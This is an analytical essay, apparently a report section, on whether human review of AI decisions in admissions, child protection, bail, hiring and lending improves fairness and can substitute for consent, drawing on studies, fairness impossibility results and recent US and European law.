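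*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test in college admissions. The researchers worked with a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applicants. They trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, and officers saw one of the two scores at random. If officers had simply followed the score, applicants whose better score was shown would have done much better.

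Applicants who got the higher score were at most slightly more likely to be admitted. The university admitted about 4.4 per cent of them and 4.0 per cent of those who got the lower score, a difference that could easily be chance. Results were similar for under-represented minorities and for applicants whose parents had not been to college. Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point, but from a base of 4 per cent, one point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter, which would matter to most applicants.

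The experiment had no control group without AI, and both models learned from the university's own past decisions. If both had learned the same bias against a group, officers could have passed it on in full, and comparing the models would not have revealed it. The result is encouraging about arbitrary differences between scores, but it provides little evidence about biases the models share.

### Why the results differ

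Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two comparisons. A reviewer can make decisions fairer than the AI's and still leave them as unequal as they were before the AI was introduced.

| Setting and measure | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, gap between Black and other children in investigation rates | Larger than for people with AI (simulated) | About 20 points | Smaller, but imprecise |
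| Allegheny County, gap between Black and white children in investigation rates | 17.9 points (simulated) | 7.8 points (before the tool) | 7.1 points |
| Jobindex, women's selection rate divided by men's | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.854 |
| Kentucky, racial gap in bail conditions | Smaller than for judges with AI | Smaller than for judges with AI | Largest |

The simplest explanation is that professionals mix the AI's judgement with their own. If they give the AI a weight w between 0 and 1, then:

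gap with both = w × AI's gap + (1 − w) × people's gap

If staff had given the tool and their own judgment equal weight, Allegheny County's gap would have been about 13 points. It was 7.1, close to what the staff had produced by themselves, so the weight they gave the tool (w) was near zero as far as race was concerned. On this account, they compared well with the tool mainly because their own gap was much smaller. Where people's own gap is larger than the AI's, the same independence produces a larger disparity than following the AI would. Human gaps larger than the AI's may be common in courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm that replaced bail judges could have cut crime or jailing substantially while reducing racial disparities.

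In Kentucky, judges using the AI made more unequal decisions than either the AI or judges alone, which a weighted average of the two can't explain. The judges' overrides must have affected the two groups unevenly. The Colorado teams and Danish recruiters had smaller disparities when using AI than either the AI or the professionals alone, though the Colorado figures are imprecise and the Danish ones compare different vacancies.

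Grimon and Mills favour private information as the explanation, and it fits the child protection results well, since the staff knew the allegation and the score didn't include it. But judges also know things that a score leaves out, and this doesn't always help them. In a study of 62 bail judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, the judges who did better than the algorithm were stricter with defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave. Private information also includes a person's face and accent. At Jobindex, the recruiters saw careers and skills but no names or photos, which may be one reason their extra judgement helped women.

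The direction of the professionals' own bias matters less than one might expect. Without the score, Colorado's teams were much harsher towards low-risk Black children than towards others, the same pattern as in Kentucky. But the teams seem to have changed their minds when they saw a low score, while Kentucky's judges overrode it. Discussion may be one reason, because a team member who wanted to investigate a low-scoring family had to persuade about four colleagues, whereas a judge sets bail alone. Larger teams showed bigger gains in fairness on some measures, but Grimon and Mills did not assign team sizes at random. Discussion can't be essential, because each Jobindex vacancy in the study had a single recruiter. The Colorado trial also included so few Black children that luck could plausibly explain the contrast between the teams and the judges.

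More time per case might help too. In Colorado, nearly all the health benefits occurred in complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. At Jobindex, where recruiters checked the AI's list, the women-to-men ratio was 0.734 among candidates whose summaries they saw, 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened, and 0.854 among those they contacted. Both patterns suggest that closer attention goes with fairer results. But the Colorado teams did not spend significantly longer on cases with scores, so extra time doesn't explain the score's benefits. None of these studies tested the effect of time by randomly giving some professionals more of it.

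Incentives may explain more than researchers have tested. A judge who releases a defendant who then commits a serious crime may face public anger, while a judge who needlessly detains someone rarely hears about it. A judge can also be harsh to one defendant without having to be lenient to another. By contrast, the Colorado agency could not investigate everyone, and Jobindex recruiters could contact only a limited number of people. Under such limits, choosing one person on a weak suspicion or a vague preference means passing over someone with a stronger case, which may encourage people to compare cases more carefully.

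The lender's reviewer is closer to the judge in this respect. If she refuses a loan that the system recommended approving, no other applicant is affected, and the accounts never show whether the refusal was wrong. But if she approves a loan against the system's recommendation and the borrower defaults, the file identifies her as the person who approved it.

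## Can a reviewer who sees one case at a time detect unfairness between groups?

Researchers found the disparities in Colorado, Allegheny County and Denmark by adding up thousands of decisions, but the lender's reviewer reads one file at a time. She can catch a mistake like the misread parental leave because the file also holds the facts that contradict it. No single file can show whether the lender refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, so she could correct a wrong decision every day for a year without noticing such a pattern.

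Reviewing only totals, by contrast, can miss wrong decisions in individual cases. The lender's approval rates could be identical for two groups while hundreds of people in each get the wrong decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people who review only aggregate performance can cover far more decisions but notice harm to individuals late.

### Three measures

There are three common ways to measure equality between groups. In the formulas below, P(refused | A) is the share of group A that the lender refuses, and P(refused | would repay, A) is the share it refuses among members of group A who would repay.

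Equal selection rates means that the lender refuses the same share of each group:

P(refused | A) = P(refused | B)

Equal error rates means that it wrongly refuses the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, and wrongly approves the same share of those who would default:

P(refused | would repay, A) = P(refused | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

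Equal predictive value means that a refusal is right equally often in each group:

P(would default | refused, A) = P(would default | refused, B)

The lender can calculate selection rates from its own records, but not error rates or the predictive value of a refusal, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even for selection rates, it needs to know who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't record this. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a study of how the Dutch student finance agency profiled students, estimated the share with a non-European migration background from aggregated data because the individual data were too sensitive to use.

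### How many files it takes

Suppose the lender offers a cheaper loan with stricter conditions, and approves 30 per cent of applicants from group A and 24 per cent from group B. With 5,000 applicants in each group, it approves 1,500 people from group A and 1,200 from group B. At group A's rate, another 300 people in group B would have got the loan.

Any small pile of files will show some difference by chance. A common standard is to collect enough cases to detect a real gap 80 per cent of the time, while raising a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time if there is no gap. The number needed from each group is roughly:

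n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06²

The 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much approvals vary by chance, and 0.06 is the gap between the groups' approval rates. The formula gives about 860 cases per group.

A reviewer who reads 100 files from each group, about a week's work, has roughly a 16 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant gap. Nearly one time in five, group B will do at least as well as group A in those files. An audit of all 10,000 applications will almost always find the gap, because it is nearly seven times the size of the expected random error.

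The reviewer would reach 860 files per group after about two months, so she could detect the gap alone, but only if she kept a recorded count by group. If ten reviewers each tested their own files, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm even if no gap existed.

A real gap isn't necessarily unfair, either. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants. Women had tended to apply to departments that were harder for anyone to get into, and once statisticians accounted for this, they found a small bias in women's favour. The lender would similarly need to check whether groups A and B had applied for the same loans with similar finances.

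### Why each refusal looks defensible

Suppose two applicants both have a 10 per cent risk of default, right at the lender's limit, and both have changed jobs recently. The reviewer approves the one from group A and, a week later, refuses the one from group B because of the job change. The reason is true and relevant, so another reviewer who opens the second file will find nothing wrong with the refusal. The evidence of unequal treatment is in the first file, which she has no reason to open. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* that people trying to recognise discrimination often lack the comparison cases they need.

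In an experiment, the psychologist Diana Cordova and her colleagues invented a company that underpaid women in all ten of its departments. Half of their student participants saw the figures for sex, performance and salary in one large table, and the others saw them one department at a time. Those with the table were much more likely to spot the discrimination, according to Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*. Opotow (1992) reports in *Affirmative Action and Social Justice* that people in Cordova's research who saw the data case by case did notice that women earned less, but only those who saw aggregate data attributed this to sex discrimination. A reviewer might likewise notice several refusals of women in one week and explain each by its own facts.

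Case-by-case reading does catch blatant unfairness. In another experiment with ten invented departments, reported in *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, people easily noticed when the better-qualified sex in a department had the lower salary. They found it harder to notice when the better-qualified sex earned more, but by less than it should have. With most loan files, the reviewer has even less to go on because she doesn't see two applicants side by side.

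People also suspect discrimination more readily in some kinds of decisions than in others. Jakob and colleagues taught participants a rule for who deserved a pay rise, then asked them to flag decisions that might be biased. Participants were more likely to suspect discrimination when the company had denied a rise than when it had granted an undeserved one, and when the case matched the usual stereotype about who is discriminated against. But a lender can also create a gap between groups by approving weak applicants from group A, and a reviewer who reads only refusals will never see those files.

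Even totals can mislead if they cover only the approvals or only the refusals. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judge the same decisions differently depending on whether they see who was accepted or who was rejected, because they expect equal numbers in whichever list they see. In the lender's case, group A makes up 56 per cent of the approvals and 48 per cent of the refusals, so a reviewer would probably suspect bias after seeing only the approvals but not after seeing only the refusals.

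### A conflict that no reviewer can remove

A reviewer with complete figures would still have to decide which measure to equalise. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, made this problem famous. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the tool's error rates were unequal. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the label had equal predictive value, meaning that it was correct about equally often for both groups.

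Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both were right, and that the one result followed from the other. Her proof uses a formula that holds for any group:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

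Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, but the base rate is 50 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 150 | 90 |
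| PPV | 350/500 = 70% | 210/300 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 13% |

An innocent person in the group with the higher base rate is more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

Suppose a judge reviews every label and wants to lower the higher false positive rate from 30 per cent to 13. If she keeps the PPV at 70 per cent, she has to label so few people in that group high-risk that she misses 70 per cent of its reoffenders instead of 30. She could instead raise the other group's false positive rate to 30 per cent without changing its FNR. A high-risk label would then be right 70 per cent of the time in one group and 50 per cent in the other, and 120 more people who would not have reoffended would be labelled high-risk.

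She can't avoid this by using her own judgement, because the formula only rearranges the counts in the table. It applies to any yes-or-no decisions, whether an algorithm, a judge or both made them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: a score means the same risk in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and so do non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. They say this applies equally to human decision-makers.

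A reviewer can reduce the conflict by being more accurate. If private information let her raise the PPV to 0.9 and cut the FNR to 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 10 and about 4 per cent, a gap of 6 points instead of 17. This improvement would come from knowing more about each person, not from balancing the groups.

The result requires that the base rates differ and that the decision-maker makes mistakes. With yes-or-no labels, it also doesn't apply in the unlikely case that nobody is falsely labelled high-risk, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. The measured difference in base rates must also reflect a real difference in behaviour. Courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests, and if the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, some of the difference comes from policing. Correcting the data might then shrink the conflict,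 but a reviewer who sees one file can't tell by how much.

The conflict also matters only if more than one of the measures should be equal across groups. Chouldechova finds equal selection rates hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Some would also drop equal error rates, because a group with more people near the cutoff for high risk will suffer more errors even if a judge treats everyone with the same risk alike. That is a serious argument, but an innocent defendant's chance of being labeled high-risk would still depend on her group. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any of the measures over the others.

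The law may not settle which fairness measure to use either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that someone who oversees a hiring system under Article 14 should apply EU non-discrimination law, not the statistical measure that the provider chose. But that law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, so it doesn't specify a measure. If ten reviewers each choose their own, an applicant's treatment will depend on which reviewer gets her file. It would be better for someone who has to defend the choice in public to make it once for everyone.

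### People the reviewer never sees

A reviewer can treat everyone she sees equally and still produce an unequal result if an earlier step filtered the groups unequally. Suppose recruitment software screens 1,000 equally qualified applicants from each of two groups and passes on 600 from group A and 400 from group B. If the reviewer interviews half of each group she receives, she interviews 300 people from group A and 200 from group B. To interview 300 from each, she would have to interview 75 per cent of the group B applicants she receives, and she can't know this unless she can see who applied.

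The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes how discrimination can accumulate across the stages of a process such as getting a job or a home. For example, if a recruiter places a woman one grade too low when she joins, a manager who later promotes everyone by the same rule will carry the mistake forward without adding any bias of his own.

Filtering cases before review can hurt a group even if nobody is prejudiced against it. When a group's outcomes are harder for a model to predict, its members tend to get scores nearer the middle. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that such groups are likely to be under-represented when an organisation selects people by risk. If a hospital offers extra care to the patients with the highest scores, a doctor who reviews that list can remove people who don't need the care, but she won't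 see those left off because the model's predictions for them were too uncertain to produce a high score.

### Sending only the uncertain cases

Selective review also determines whose cases a person reviews. It works best if the system has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong, but low confidence may be a more reliable sign of error in one group than in another.

Suppose the lender's system makes 500 errors in group A and 800 in group B. The rule that picks out uncertain cases sends reviewers 400 of group A's errors but only 300 of group B's, because the system made many of its group B errors with high confidence. If reviewers correct 60 per cent of the errors they see and create no new ones, 260 errors remain in group A and 620 in group B. Review has reduced errors in both groups but widened the gap between them from 300 to 360.

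In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this kind of pattern in five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. They let models decline to answer when their confidence was low, and measured accuracy on the remaining answers. In a language task, when the models declined half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next-worst-served group, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photos, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model declined more cases, because its most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

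The X-ray task shows why confident errors can be dangerous. The model had to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. It had partly learned to detect the tube instead, so it did badly on patients who had the fluid but no tube. Those patients may not have been treated yet, and a doctor's review would be most useful for them.

Not all of these groups were demographic, and the models are now old. Jones and colleagues also didn't study how people handled the cases that the models referred to them. Excellent reviewers might have narrowed the gap on those cases, but they couldn't have corrected errors in the cases that the models decided without review. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for each group from the start, declining uncertain cases helped every group. That training requires data on who belongs to which group.

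A model can also be less certain about one group, which sends its members to reviewers more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this under British law, with consumer credit as one example. Lenders may have shorter or patchier records for people from groups they have historically underserved, so a model is less certain about them. If the lender hides uncertain predictions and asks a loan officer to decide unaided, people with fuller records get quick, consistent decisions, while the others wait longer and depend more on which officer they get.

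Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but it would have to show that less harmful alternatives wouldn't work. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow, though they admit that an officer may take the flag as a reason to refuse. They also present evidence that most overrides by lenders are no better than chance or favour people who are already advantaged, but it comes from a study of bail judges.

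Extra review can help applicants, although Sargeant and colleagues treat it mostly as a burden in their legal analysis. The applicant with the parental leave got her loan only because somebody opened her file, and people with patchy records may gain the most from a reviewer who asks for a payslip. Whether more review hurts or helps them depends on the delay and on how good the reviewers are, neither of which the legal analysis measures. A lender could find out by also sending reviewers a random sample of the cases where the model is confident, and comparing what they correct in each group.

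### Showing reviewers the totals

If the reviewer's screen showed the totals, she could see that the lender approves 30 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B. Software can also help her find the files behind a pattern. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a tool that ranks hiring decisions by how strongly bias seems to have affected each one. Reviewing the top 5 per cent found 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 per cent for a random selection, though nearly half of the harmed candidates were ranked lower and would be missed.

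The reviewer still has to decide what to do with the next file. Suppose it belongs to a woman in group B who falls just short of the limit. To close the gap, the lender would have to approve 300 of the 3,800 people in group B whom it refused, or about one in thirteen. The totals don't show whether this woman resembles those 300 or the other 3,500. If the reviewer approves her because of the totals, the lender will still refuse an applicant from group A with the same finances, and the people in group B whom it wrongly refused last month will still have no loan. The woman may also be left with a debt she can't repay.

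The totals are more useful if they help the lender find the cause of a disparity. If the lender discovers that its system misreads parental leave, the reviewer can check every file for leave, for men and women alike. She then changes a decision because of a fact about the applicant, not to improve a percentage.

The case is harder if people in group B with a score of 14 per cent default only 9 per cent of the time and the lender can't find out why. Lowering their scores would make each prediction more accurate, so it seems fair to them as individuals. But two people with identical files would then get different decisions because of their group. People who care most about accuracy will accept this, while those who think a lender should never look at someone's sex or race will not.

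British law mostly takes the stricter view. Direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Sargeant and colleagues quote the judge Lady Hale that, however benign the motives, "the law admits of no defence". There are narrow exceptions, such as allowing an employer to prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group to an equally qualified rival, but not as a routine policy. A loan officer who approves people from group B to correct the totals would probably break the law.

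The United States has similar limits. In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting test scores by race. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court said the city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a lawsuit over the totals, not just a fear of being sued.

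That fear is now weaker, because the federal government has turned against disparate impact, the rule that a neutral practice can be illegal if it harms one group more than others. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, declared the employment regulator's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. The Justice Department said they had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and the statute still allows disparate impact claims. The same month, the regulator withdrew its guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers who favour a group can no longer cite them in their defence. A new federal rule also removed disparate impact from the main law on credit discrimination, but Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes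 that it survives in housing law and in many states.

None of this prevents a lender from collecting statistics on outcomes by group. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, points out that these statistics can also serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, so an American company that stops collecting them may miss a problem that a court later finds. British public bodies must check for bias, but private lenders have no equivalent duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, although nobody had proved that it was.

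## Can human review take the place of consent?

Suppose the lender has fixed its scoring system, compared its results by group and given its reviewers plenty of time. A woman who applies for an £8,000 loan writes on the form that she doesn't want an AI system to score her, because it will draw conclusions about her private life from what she buys. The lender scores her anyway. The system puts her chance of default at 6 per cent, a reviewer spends ten minutes on her file and agrees, and she gets the loan.

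The decision is correct, and a reviewer with the power to change it has checked it. But she had asked the lender not to let its system go through her spending. The system had already done so by the time the reviewer opened her file, and he can't undo that.

An applicant gives or refuses consent before the system runs, and by refusing she can stop the lender from using it on her at all. The lender's employee reviews the output afterward and can change only the result. More training or time would make him a better reviewer, but it wouldn't give him the applicant's permission.

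The lender could reply that it never needed the applicant's permission. It is lending its own money, and banks don't usually ask applicants to consent to a human underwriter or the underwriter's rules of thumb. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish how well someone uses power from what entitles them to it. You may be far better with money than a friend who spends on impulse, but you have no right to run her finances. In their view, accuracy and fairness can't by themselves entitle a deployer to use AI to make decisions about people.

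The friend is an easier case than the loan, because her money is her own. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that lenders, insurers and employers may already have a legitimate power to decide, but they look for new permission where AI changes the relationship, such as by giving an outside company a say. COMPAS, for example, gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over which defendants stayed in jail before trial. So the loan applicant's objection is fairly weak if the system only does the underwriter's calculations faster. It is much stronger if the system analyzes purchases that no underwriter would have examined, or if a vendor she has never heard of sets the rules.

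### Three things a person might agree to

The most familiar kind of consent covers the use of personal data. As Pistilli and Trevelin argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), AI makes it hard for this consent to be informed and specific, because people can't foresee what a system will infer about them. The American retailer Target, for example, worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. One father complained about the baby advertisements sent to his teenage daughter, and later learned that she was pregnant. Customers who let the shop record their purchases had hardly agreed to let it infer their pregnancies.

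Agreeing to be judged with AI is separate from agreeing to share data or to be judged by a person. An applicant may be happy for the lender to hold her bank statements and for an underwriter to read them, but not for a system to score her. Another applicant may accept the score and object only to the lender using his file to train the next version of the system. Agreeing to that use is harder to reverse. The lender can stop scoring someone tomorrow, but Pistilli and Trevelin point out that removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult and may mean retraining it.

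Some deployments also impose risks on people who never use the system. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. In an early validation study, given one patient with the disease and one without, the software gave the sick patient the higher score about 84 per cent of the time. If it misses a case, the patient goes home untreated and may infect relatives or strangers on a bus. Nobody could have asked these people for consent, because they never had an X-ray.

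Human review would help the strangers on the bus somewhat, since a radiologist might catch some of the missed cases, but the passengers still would not have agreed to anything. It does not help the applicant who objected to the use of her data, and it may make things worse for her, because a bank employee is now also reading the purchases she didn't want a system to study.

### Both in Europe, one or the other in California

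Article 22 of the GDPR treats consent and review as complements. A lender may rely on explicit consent for a solely automated decision, but it must still let the applicant contest the result and obtain human intervention. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018), in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, add that the reviewer must contribute something meaningful. Otherwise the applicant can contest the second decision too.

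But review can displace consent even in Europe if it comes early enough. When a reviewer takes a meaningful part in every decision, the decisions aren't solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't require the lender to justify them by a contract, a statute or consent. (The lender still needs a legal basis for using the data, but that doesn't have to be consent either.)

Veale and colleagues infer that a system people expect to outperform them must always count as solely automated, because a reviewer who routinely disagreed with it would be arbitrary at best and harmful at worst. A lender would then find it harder to avoid Article 22 as its AI improved. The lung pathologists give this argument some support, since they were usually wrong when they disagreed with the AI. But reviewers can have information the system lacks, such as the parental leave, which is a reason to doubt the word "always".

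Britain has moved further from relying on consent. Under its new rules, explicit consent matters mainly when a solely automated decision uses sensitive data. The woman who wrote on her form would get a notice, and a reviewer if she asked for one, but she would have no veto.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) give people a right to opt out of automated tools that make significant decisions about them. PYMNTS lists these as decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. However, a business can choose to withhold the opt-out if it offers a qualifying human appeal.

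| | Opt-out | Human appeal |
|---|---|---|
| When a person can use it | Before the tool runs, or later | After the decision |
| What it does | The business must not start using the tool on her, or must stop within 15 business days | A reviewer can overturn the decision |
| What the business must explain beforehand | How to opt out, and how it decides about people who do | How to appeal |

To handle appeals, the business must appoint a reviewer who knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, considers whatever the person sends in, and has the authority to change the decision. Appealing must be easy and take few steps.

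Some people have no right to opt out or to appeal. In hiring and educational admissions, a business can refuse the opt-out without offering an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants would perform, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers tools that allocate work or set pay. The business must name the exception in its notice. A job applicant may therefore learn that AI will decide whether to hire her and that she can avoid this only by not applying, though she can still ask how the tool reached its result.

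An appeal also does nothing for people who object to the tool but get a favorable decision. Suppose a company in Los Angeles uses a tool to choose which 300 of its 1,000 employees to promote, and 50 of them object to having AI assess them. If the company offers the opt-out, it has to consider all 50 another way. If it offers the appeal, the tool assesses all 50. Assuming they are promoted at the same rate as their colleagues, 35 are turned down and can ask a reviewer to look again. The other 15 are promoted and have no reason to appeal, although the company ignored their objections too.

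Many employees would still prefer the appeal. With the opt-out, they have to choose before they know whether the tool will help or hurt them, and their silence counts as agreement, which makes the opt-out weaker than real consent. An appeal comes when they have something to lose, and it lets them supply facts that the tool lacked. But an employee who would rather have the opt-out can't insist on it.

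A business can also avoid offering either right by involving a person before the decision, because the tool then falls outside these rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers public comments, records the complaint that minimal human involvement would let influential systems escape oversight. The agency replied that a business can't exempt itself by self-certifying, and that analysing an output includes spending the necessary time on it.

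It is too early to say how many people would opt out if they could, because the California Privacy Protection Agency gave businesses until January 2027 to comply.

### What a doctor has to tell the patient

Doctors take individual consent more seriously than lenders do, but as reviewers they also have long training and a duty to the patient. Suppose a man with prostate cancer has to choose between surgery and regular monitoring. His doctor explains the risks of both and recommends surgery. She doesn't mention that an AI system suggested it after analysing his records, or that she checked the suggestion and agreed. He consents to the operation, but is his consent informed?

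The legal scholar Glenn Cohen discussed a case much like this in a 2020 article and concluded that the doctor had probably met her legal duty. Informed consent law in the United States mostly concerns the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. Some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Under either standard, Cohen thought courts would generally not hold doctors liable for failing to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. Doctors have always drawn on sources they don't list for the patient, such as journal articles, half-remembered lectures and how their last few dozen patients fared.

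Cohen thought the duty to disclose might extend further if the patient asks about AI, if the system is unusually opaque, if the hospital uses it to cut costs, or if it plays a very large role in the decision. Human review matters most to the last condition. A doctor who works out the case herself uses the AI much as she would a textbook, but if she signs whatever it suggests, she has handed over the decision and the patient has a stronger claim to know. The patient can't tell which his doctor is doing, though, and is unlikely to ask unless someone tells him AI was involved.

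California and Texas have since passed laws that differ on whether a professional's review removes the duty to tell patients about AI. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to attach a notice when generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, unless a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed it. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis both to review the records it creates and to tell the patient they are using it. A broader Texas act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a patient's treatment, normally by the day the treatment starts.

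The Texas laws give patients a right to know about the use of AI but no right to refuse it. A 2025 Illinois law is stricter for psychotherapy. It requires therapists to review and approve any treatment plan that AI proposes, and to get the client's written consent before using AI to support therapy in sessions that are recorded or transcribed.

California's exemption makes sense for messages. A doctor who reads, corrects and sends a draft is effectively its author, and patients would soon stop reading a notice attached to every message. The same exemption would be a poor rule for diagnosis, because the patient may have a use for knowing that software was involved. For example, if he gets a second opinion from a hospital that runs the same software, the two doctors' agreement is weaker evidence than he thinks.

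Recent guidance falls between these positions. In 2025, the legal scholar Michelle Mello and two colleagues proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* that hospitals base what they tell patients on how much harm an error could cause and whether patients could act on the information. This would spare patients a long list of software, but it could let a hospital disclose less by offering no alternative, since patients who can't refuse are less able to act on what they're told. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, advised in September 2025 that patients should know when AI directly affects their care and that hospitals should seek consent where relevant.

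Brown and Yamoah propose stricter rules for AI that diagnoses patients without a clinician. They argue that a patient's right to know about the system, refuse it or seek human review follows from established principles of consent. They also list informed consent and human override as separate requirements, so a hospital couldn't offer one in place of the other. But their proposal leaves out systems whose every output a clinician checks because, they argue, responsibility then stays with the clinician. That doesn't settle the prostate patient's case, because having a responsible doctor helps him if the operation goes wrong, but he still wouldn't know beforehand what her advice was based on.

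### When consent is worth little

Consent is often worth much less in practice than the loan example suggests. Stone and Mittelstadt find that AI makes it hard for consent to be either informed or voluntary.

Many people can't consent because they don't know that a system is being used to judge them. A notice can fix that. The harder problem is that few people would understand a model with millions of interacting parts, even if the lender published it. Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some of the public will never understand such systems well enough to give meaningful consent.

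This second worry demands more understanding than valid consent requires. Patients give valid consent to general anaesthetics, although even scientists don't fully understand how these work. They need to know what the doctor will do, what might go wrong and what else they could choose. Pistilli and Trevelin mention a theory that fits this well, which the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill developed for medicine and Catherine Flick applied to information technology. On this theory, someone who consents waives an expectation she is normally entitled to hold. The lender would have to tell the applicant plainly which expectation she is waiving, for example that a person will read her application before the lender decides, but it wouldn't have to teach her statistics.

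The lack of alternatives is the more serious problem. A defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. If every bank uses AI, an applicant can't avoid it by going elsewhere, and a school that admits pupils without an algorithm may be too far away to be realistic. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of Facebook, which people could use only if they accepted tracking across other websites and apps. In 2019, Germany's competition authority ruled that Facebook had abused its dominant position by doing this, even though users had accepted the terms.

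Poor and marginalised people usually have the fewest alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt observe that if consent were what made AI decisions legitimate, these people would be the most likely to face illegitimate ones, and conclude that consent can at best justify systems where little is at stake. This is a good reason not to rely on consent from someone who urgently needs a loan, but it is no reason to ignore her refusal, which is more convincing because she needs the loan.

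Many state decisions have never rested on individual consent. Parents in Allegheny County can't choose whether child welfare hotline staff see a risk score, and if they could, those with the most to hide would probably refuse first. Tax inspections and fraud checks would fail for the same reason if they required consent. A person who objects to a credit score is asking for a right to refuse that nobody has ever had with the tax office.

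### A way to say no

The lack of alternatives is also the best argument for keeping people involved. Suppose a law requires every bank to ask applicants before scoring them. An applicant who says no gets no loan unless someone at the bank can decide on her application without the score. If the banks have dismissed their underwriters, she can only agree or go without, and the consent form is a formality. A lender that keeps staff who can judge applications makes refusal possible and gives agreement some meaning.

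A human route is therefore necessary for valid consent, but it can't replace consent. A bank with plenty of underwriters still doesn't have applicants' permission if it never asks them what they want.

Ordinary review doesn't provide such a route either. The reviewer who agreed with the 6 per cent score was examining an AI output that the applicant had asked the lender not to produce. The applicant needed a person to decide without AI. Colorado's appeal reviewers work without AI assistance, but only after the tool has contributed to a refusal.

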